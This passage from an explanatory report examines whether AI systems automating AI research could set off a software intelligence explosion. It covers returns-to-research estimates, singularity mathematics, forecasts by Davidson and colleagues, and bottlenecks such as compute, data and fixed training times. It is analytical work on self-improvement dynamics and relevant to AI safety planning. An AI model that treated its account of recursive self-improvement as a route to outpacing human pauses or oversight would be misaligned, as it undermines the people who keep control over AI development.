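Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't count papers, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Over a similar period, the efficiency of language-model training improved about threefold a year. They guessed from OpenAI's spending that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research input and people for the rest. These figures give an r of about 0.96 (own calculation), just below the threshold.

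People draw somewhat different conclusions from evidence like this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the returns to software research may be high enough for an explosion and recommends preparing for one, but calls the evidence inconclusive. One online post is titled *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*. AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues were more doubtful, with a median estimate of a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of general ability.

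### Software and compute grew together

The most serious problem with the estimates for AI is that they come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly. Researchers used those chips to test their ideas, so some of the progress the estimates credit to researchers may be due to compute. Some ideas also work much better at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of compute but fairly small ones with little. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, so r would probably be lower than the historical record suggests.

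*I put roughly 50% probability* reports that algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year while research labour doubled and hardware quadrupled. The value of r implied by these figures depends on how much of the improvement came from labour. If all of it did, r is between about 1.6 and 2, which points to an explosion. If half of it did, r is between 0.8 and 1, which points to progress fading (own calculation).

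Ho and Whitfill's own calculation weighs against an explosion. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the research input and its supply stops growing, r falls to a third of its estimated value, which puts all their estimates below 1. The calculation assumes a simple formula for how labour and compute combine, and it does not cover whether AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of compute.

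### Errors in other directions

Some of the other known errors probably make r look too low. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer uses "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a network, which were heavily inspired by work in computer vision. OpenAI's staff numbers also leave out the academic research the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies. If so, the total research effort behind language models has grown more slowly than the company figures suggest, and each increase in effort has achieved more.

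Most estimates also leave out improvements that come after a model's initial training on text, including better ways for it to use tools. Chan and colleagues think counting these could raise r.

The effect of AI researchers becoming cleverer as well as more numerous is harder to predict. Ord points out that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. A million mediocre researchers might never make a discovery that one brilliant researcher would, and if so, gains in ability matter more than the equation assumes. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. If A measured intelligence instead, the same research effort would have produced less growth, and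 r would be lower.

The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs to operate, but existing estimates of r for AI are based on the compute needed for training. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

Even perfect data wouldn't settle whether the equation still holds during an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an automated research workforce might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough researchers, it gives any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the software's current quality limits how much additional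 researchers can achieve, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing records will add little, and propose experiments instead. A company could randomly give some research teams more compute than others and compare how many useful advances each team makes. This would help separate the researchers' contribution from that of the chips. Other experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or how much apparent software progress comes from better data. The largest tests would cost as much as training a leading model, so very few organisations could run them.

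## How fast and how far an explosion could go

Even if the experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose showed that r is well above 1, meaning that automated AI research speeds itself up, we wouldn't know how fast progress would become or where it would stop. That depends on how long each round of improvement takes and how much room for improvement is left.

### Three kinds of growth

Suppose software quality starts at 1 and doubles every year. Growth is then exponential, and quality reaches 32 after five years.

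Growth is faster than exponential if the rate of doubling keeps rising. For example, software quality might double once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. After five years it would be about two billion times its starting level. It would soon reach absurd levels, though it would still be finite at any given date.

Growth can also reach infinity on a particular date, as in Solomonoff's "speed explosion", where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of its publication. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), written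 a month before the predicted date, mentions the forecast.

Once r is above 1, the equation in the previous section always produces a singularity, so it leaves out the middle case. Ord shows that this result depends on the equation's form. If software improved at a rate of A × log A instead of a power of A, growth would stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. Kurzweil preferred this version because he found it hard to see how "infinite information processing" could come "from a finite world".

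### Why the length of each round matters

AI systems improve in rounds. A company trains a model, the model helps to build its successor, and the successor can't help with anything until it is ready. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity by a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
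2. The improvements add up to an infinite total.

The first condition is the hard one to meet. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total after a year is finite, however large the individual gains are.

Rounds can keep getting shorter without producing a singularity. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit. But if round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n, the total is finite, and even tiny improvements can add up to infinity within that time. After ten rounds the two schedules are only about ten days apart (own calculation), so nobody watching could tell which one allows a singularity. Ord similarly concludes that, without strong assumptions, measurements of real AI progress over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity.

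A rising growth rate doesn't prove that a system's growth will reach infinity. If a system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would grow faster than exponentially, but it would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, likewise notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily mean the next one will take less time.

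Solomonoff's series, which begins with a two-year doubling, meets both conditions. The table shows what happens to the series if manufacturing a new generation of chips always takes at least three months (own calculation).

| Computer speed | Date reached with no minimum | Date reached with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| 4 times | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| 8 times | Month 42 | Month 42 |
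| 16 times | Month 45 | Month 45 |
| 32 times | Month 46.5 | Month 48 |
| 256 times | Month 47.8 | Month 57 |
| 1,024 times | Just before month 48 | Month 63 |
| Infinite | Month 48 | Never |

The two series are identical until month 45. After that, the one with a minimum settles into exponential growth, with speed rising sixteenfold every year. That is still much faster than doubling every two years.

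Ord thinks AI research probably has a minimum of this kind. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as rewriting the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. But that program is only a small part of an AI system, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a new technology for printing chips can take decades. AI might shorten all these times considerably without bringing any close to zero.

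Training is the most obvious delay for software. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of making models better. In a 2025 research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion. If training runs initially take 100 days, it takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months.

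Li and colleagues changed the standard equation so that better software adds to research labour only after a fixed delay. They proved that any such delay rules out a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in a finite time. But growth can still be too fast to manage. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the number of doublings achieved so far would eventually double about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that was a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better about six months later. The proof assumes that all the feedback is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system that can also make some improvements to itself instantly.

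Ord adds that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, could be dangerous.

### Where progress would level off

Ord sketches a plausible course for an explosion in which each round improves AI by the same percentage:

1. At first, human researchers do the work and progress is exponential.
2. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential.
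3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches some upper limit, and progress slows until it levels off.

On this account, the faster-than-exponential stage ends when the rounds can't get any shorter. AI could still improve enormously after that. How far it gets depends on which limit it meets first, and Ord lists six:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could still lose a game in which the other side had too large an advantage.
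- Resources are limited. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of what a different kind of program could do with the same compute.
- Training data may contain too little about some skills, especially those that people can't easily put into words.
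- The first self-improving system may have flaws that stop progress before any of these limits matters.

An explosion could stop far below the first limit. People who imagine it ending in something close to omniscience are assuming that no other limit counts. Two explosions could also stop at different levels, for example if one started from a better kind of neural network.

### Putting numbers on a software explosion

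To show how much the timing depends on r, Li and colleagues took a range of estimates from about 0.7 to 2.1 and calculated how long the standard equation would take to reach infinity in the cases where r is above 1. The median was 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast of real AI development.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden did attempt a forecast, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They begin at the point where AI fully automates AI research. By this they mean that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The amount of compute then stays fixed while the software improves. Three quantities largely determine what happens next:

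| Quantity | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 orders of magnitude | 11 orders of magnitude | 16 orders of magnitude |

Davidson and Houlden treat each order of magnitude (a tenfold increase) in effective compute as a year of AI progress, because that is about how much it has recently grown each year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

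Davidson and Houlden compared several ways of estimating the immediate speed-up. A survey of five AI researchers implied that software progress would become 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on how the question was worded. Interviews about working with less compute implied 21 times. A simple economic formula gave 15 times, since it assumes that having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast and that having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. They chose a lower central estimate, partly because less capable AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

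They start from an estimate of r of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training also makes AI researchers more capable, then raise it to about 4 for improvements made after training. They then reduce it to 3 because experiments would no longer get more compute each year, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger computers to invent new methods for. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before full automation arrives.

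The result is sensitive to small changes in these adjustments. For the doubling, Davidson and Houlden chose 2 as a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead of 2 gives a final value of r of about 1.0, on the line between acceleration and fading (own calculation).

The room for improvement is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of about four orders of magnitude, or between two and six given the uncertainty. They think software could also surpass the brain's efficiency, partly because a person doesn't live long enough to learn everything a brain of that size could hold, and spends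 little of that time studying AI. Artificial networks also avoid some of the physical constraints on brains. Multiplying their highest guesses together gives 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, which they cut to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

They ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges, and assumed that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. The results, in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, were:

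| | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 3 years' progress | 57% | 41% |
| Chance of at least 10 years' progress | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to about 60% and 20%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. They think getting 30 years of progress in one year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a radically new approach to AI.

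The one-year figures depend heavily on the guess about the immediate speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress, and ten years requires twenty. On their assumptions, the immediate speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least sixfold and a 17% chance of being at least twentyfold (own calculation). These chances almost match the simulation's one-year results, so the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down must roughly cancel out over a full year. Acceleration makes more difference over four months. Even a constant 32-fold speed-up would produce only about five years of overall progress in that time, so the 12% chance of ten years must come from runs that speed up further.

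Davidson and Houlden call their forecast a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They extrapolate smooth trends, which leaves out radical new approaches and sudden dead ends, and they assume that nobody pauses the research to check whether it is safe or legal. But they also hold compute fixed, which probably makes the forecast too cautious, since companies would keep buying chips. When they simulated AI taking over the research gradually instead of suddenly, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. That increase probably came from the more optimistic values they also used for r and the room for improvement.

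Critics say the estimated range for the room for improvement is much too narrow. Davidson and Houlden guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning would bring a factor of 3 to 30, but nothing they cite rules out a factor of 300 or three million. Davidson agrees that this part of the estimate is especially speculative and that a wider range would be reasonable. When he raised the top of the range by a factor of a million, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points.

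The range may also be too narrow at the bottom. Davidson and Houlden's lowest value is six orders of magnitude, but the largest efficiency gain they found in past research on language models was about two orders of magnitude over three years. Ord's list also includes several reasons why progress might stop sooner.

### Chips and factories

AI could improve more than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI designs better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of producing chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

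| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and produce new chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

These are rough judgements, and they ignore obstacles such as regulation and war. They also aren't independent of the forecast above, because Davidson worked on both.

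AI would probably automate software research first. The work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own staff. Chip research involves more varied tasks and physical experiments, and specialists pass on much of their knowledge without writing it down. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have improved more slowly than other kinds of AI.

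But the slower loops could continue after software progress stalled, because they remove some of the limits that stopped it. Researchers who had run out of ideas for existing chips could develop new methods for better ones, or try methods that only work with far more compute. Chip technology also has a strong record. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that each doubling of hardware research has led to roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys.

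Chip production could keep growing for a simpler reason. If robots can build factories and more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became too hard to obtain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% when chip production is included. Together the three loops have room for about 23 orders of magnitude of improvement, or 32 if machines could capture all the sun's energy.

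Delays in building factories would still make a large difference. Increasing chip production by five orders of magnitude would require about 17 doublings. That would take about 33 years at two years per doubling, but only about four years at three months per doubling (own calculation). If a software explosion came first, it might produce AI systems that could shorten these delays.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider three scenarios plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip research aren't enough to accelerate progress by themselves, so it starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and slowly speeds up as robots build more factories. In the bumpy one, software improves very quickly by about three orders of magnitude, then progress slows until chips and factories accelerate it again. In the rapid one, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting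 AI systems shorten the delays in chips and factories so much that progress never noticeably slows. They think people have paid too little attention to the first two scenarios, in which AI becomes far more capable than humans only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

The other loops may matter even with little automation. In a simple simulation, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. As with the other singularities, the model must break down at that point.

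## What could hold an explosion back

Most of the forecasts so far assume that a growing AI workforce always has something useful to do. But that workforce could run short of computers to test ideas or data to train new models. It could also have to wait for people to finish tasks that AI can't do, or for a training run to end. Chan and colleagues think AI could overcome all of these bottlenecks, though they call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

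### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems. A company that went from two thousand researchers to two million would have a thousand times as much research labour, but each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

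How much a shortage of compute would hold back an explosion depends on how well labour can substitute for it. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like taxis and taxi drivers. AI researchers might substitute for compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. But if every good idea eventually needs a large test, labour and compute are complements.

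Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour and compute have equal weights, a standard formula is:

**research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of (compute × labour). In the table, all three quantities start at 1, and compute stays fixed while labour grows (own calculation).

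| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 (weak complements) | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour only doubles output, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase raises output 266-fold. Complements don't always prevent a large speed-up. In the row for 0.9, output has a ceiling, but research could still become many times faster before reaching it.

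### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the elasticity affects the conditions for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and r must be above 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research input must be above 1. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fell below the threshold under this second condition.

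If the elasticity is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because it would mean a fixed staff of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that decade relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes, whereas if they hardly changed the mix, the two are probably complements. Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2.6% more compute per researcher. An elasticity that high would easily allow an explosion.

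Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Suppose a company's research compute grows from 1,000 units to 4,000, while the compute needed to train its best model grows from 10 units to 100. The company can now run only 40 full-size experiments, down from 100. With this measure, the elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help either. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also let the company train a correspondingly better frontier model, so it can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

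The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to grow with frontier models to remain useful. If a small experiment reliably predicts how a large model will behave, a huge AI workforce could do a lot with the chips it has. If only experiments near the frontier scale are informative, the number of chips limits how many useful ones the workforce can run.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. But in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same year, OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs. A constant ratio also implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data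 can't be used to estimate how companies respond when that number changes. As an easy way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that further research could improve the method. But one well-known extrapolation went wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used fairly small models to work out how companies should divide extra compute between larger models and more training data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule called "Chinchilla" scaling. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the experiments.

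### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where past software progress came from. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over older models, but the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

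They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the compute to reach an easy performance target, but only about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated these gains:

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
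|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times |
| Other innovations, which help about equally at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this progress comes from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, both of which bring larger gains at larger scale. With a fixed stock of chips, software might therefore improve much more slowly than it has so far. Researchers might also miss good ideas, because a method that greatly improves large models can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test.

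The findings also affect estimates of r, which are based partly on how fast software improves. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of improvement can depend entirely on the baseline. In their example, a series of ever-larger transformers improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but does not improve compared with ordinary transformers trained with the same compute.

The 2023 figures are extrapolated a long way from experiments whose largest models had only 29 million adjustable numbers. The experiments also didn't cover better training data or anything invented after 2023, including the recent advances in reinforcement learning. And a leading company would begin a software explosion with enormous compute, so from the start it could use methods that need today's scale, and would miss out only on those that need more.

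Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but suggest that this was partly a choice. Companies kept buying chips, so researchers looked for methods that worked well on more of them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as some academic laboratories do today. That seems plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods are left to find.

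### Data

The supply of new text for training language models is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People can also write demonstrations for models to imitate, but they may struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI already does better.

In mathematics and programming, companies have partly solved this by letting models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Much of AI research also has a quick test of this kind, but testing an idea in biology may take a slow, expensive laboratory experiment with an ambiguous result.

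A shortage of data might therefore make an explosion uneven without preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to continue. AI could get better at designing algorithms very quickly while its skill at managing a hospital improved slowly because good training data was scarce.

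Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms was really progress in data, including better filtering of internet text and expensive practice problems. If Millidge is right, AI systems that only invented algorithms would achieve less than the historical record suggests. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, a small difference compared with the total gain. AI systems could also do much of the data work themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering probably brings a one-time boost, but AI could keep helping to design new practice problems.

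### Tasks that resist automation

Once AI does most of the work very quickly, the tasks it can't do determine how long a project takes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. If it does that work a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over ten days, so research speeds up only about tenfold. Making the AI even faster would hardly help. But if AI could do 99 days' worth of the work, the same increase in speed would make the project about 91 times as fast (own calculation).

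In Benjamin Jones's general model of this problem, from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The example above assumes the strongest kind of bottleneck, since every project needs all of its tasks. If researchers could switch to projects that AI can do from start to finish, the remaining human tasks would matter less.

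Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In the example, people do a tenth of the work, so research can speed up at most tenfold. If they do a twentieth of it a year later, the limit rises to twentyfold, and if their share keeps halving, the limit keeps doubling. Bottlenecks then slow research at each point without stopping it for good. This is a theoretical result for software and hardware research together, so it doesn't show that software research alone could produce explosive growth. Chan and colleagues add that we have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold progress back.

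A similar problem can arise within the software itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them a thousandfold but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up where AI helps most and then stalls until AI learns to help with the rest.

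### Steps that take a fixed time

A million extra researchers can't make a three-month training run finish within a week. Such delays set a minimum time between generations of AI, which rules out infinite growth in a finite time but still allows very fast progress.

A company could shorten its training runs by using more efficient methods. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could also keep improving the same model after its initial training instead of starting from scratch. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

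Extra chips don't always help, because some computations need the results of earlier ones. Trammell points out that more compute lets a company run more experiments at once, but that shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips.

### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell argues that the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time is also limited. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No matter how many join the team, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the factory would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". Another example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

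In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more, but automation could reverse that. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard forecasts still hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

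In the earlier example with an r of 1.39, each doubling of software quality increases the research labour needed by 65%. It also doubles the number of AI researchers, but the extra researchers help only if they can work at the same time. Progress would therefore accelerate only if each doubling raised the number who can usefully work in parallel by more than 65% (own calculation). Nobody has measured whether it does.

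AI systems have some advantages here because new copies of a model can start with everything the others know and share code and results instantly, whereas a new employee needs months to learn the job. Trammell therefore expects that when AI replaces people, the number of researchers who can work together will make a large one-time jump. Copies of one model share blind spots, but he thinks developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

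Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run a related test, which Cunningham and colleagues describe. An AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agent's first improvements were cheap, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run by one system, so it is weak evidence of what a large team of better agents could do.

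### Money, power and public consent

Companies could relieve a shortage of compute by buying more chips, but they may not be able to keep doing so at the current pace. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even fourfold annual growth multiplies compute about a thousandfold in five years. Cheaper chips offset some of the cost, but companies still need more money and electricity each year.

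AI could help pay for this itself. Davidson and colleagues include an economic feedback loop in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. That loop is still weak in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The loop is stronger for AI companies, whose revenue has typically tripled each year, but most of the money they spend still comes from investors. If investors lost patience before revenue caught up with spending, the growth in compute would slow.

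Local communities can also refuse to host data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion.

None of this would directly stop a software intelligence explosion, which by definition runs on existing chips. But it would matter if a shortage of computing power slowed the explosion, because the company couldn't quickly add more. Governments could also restrict the research itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to pause automated AI research in specific data centres, or to limit how far capabilities can increase in a given period.

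### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop is much too weak to cause an explosion. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress compared with other technologies, but he sees no sign of runaway acceleration. On the best current data, he says, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that each further advance takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to keep progress at its present pace.

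Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loop is too weak at present, but they find a smaller gap. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They assume software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, which requires each point to make research roughly 15% more productive.

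Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that increase over the 16 points. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that range is closer to the truth, each point adds only about 2% to 4%, and the loop is three and a half to seven times too weak (own calculation). Naam's figure is therefore a reasonable reading of the current evidence.

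The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the loop would need only about 7% per point (own calculation), and it would already be strong enough if the engineers' reports were accurate.

The best answer to Naam is that an average over the past two years is a poor guide to the newest systems. Suppose AI has doubled research productivity over those 16 points. If the gain was spread evenly, productivity rose about 4% per point, far below the threshold. But if the whole gain came in the last four points, it rose 19% per point, which is above the threshold (own calculation). The gains seem to be increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

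We should also expect the loop to look weak while people still do an important part of the work, because their part limits the speed-up. The loop could therefore become much stronger later even if acceleration is slow today. For Naam to be right even after full automation, something other than human labour would have to hold research back. For example, there might not be enough compute for large experiments, or ideas might get harder to find faster than AI improves.

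## What has been measured inside AI laboratories

AI companies record how they use their own systems, and some have begun to publish the figures. The figures cover three things that people often confuse: how much of the work AI does, how much faster researchers get results, and how much faster AI improves. AI can do a very large share of the work and still have a small effect on how fast AI improves.

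Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and an AI system takes over all of it and finishes almost instantly. Their other work takes as long as before, so they work about 1.7 times as fast. They still need compute to test their ideas, and if labour and compute matter equally, software improves about 1.3 times as fast. If better software brings half of AI progress and larger training runs bring the rest, AI as a whole improves only about 1.15 times as fast (own calculation).

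### AI's share of the work

By mid-2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software, according to Tom's Hardware. By Chan and colleagues' measure, which covers more than code, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

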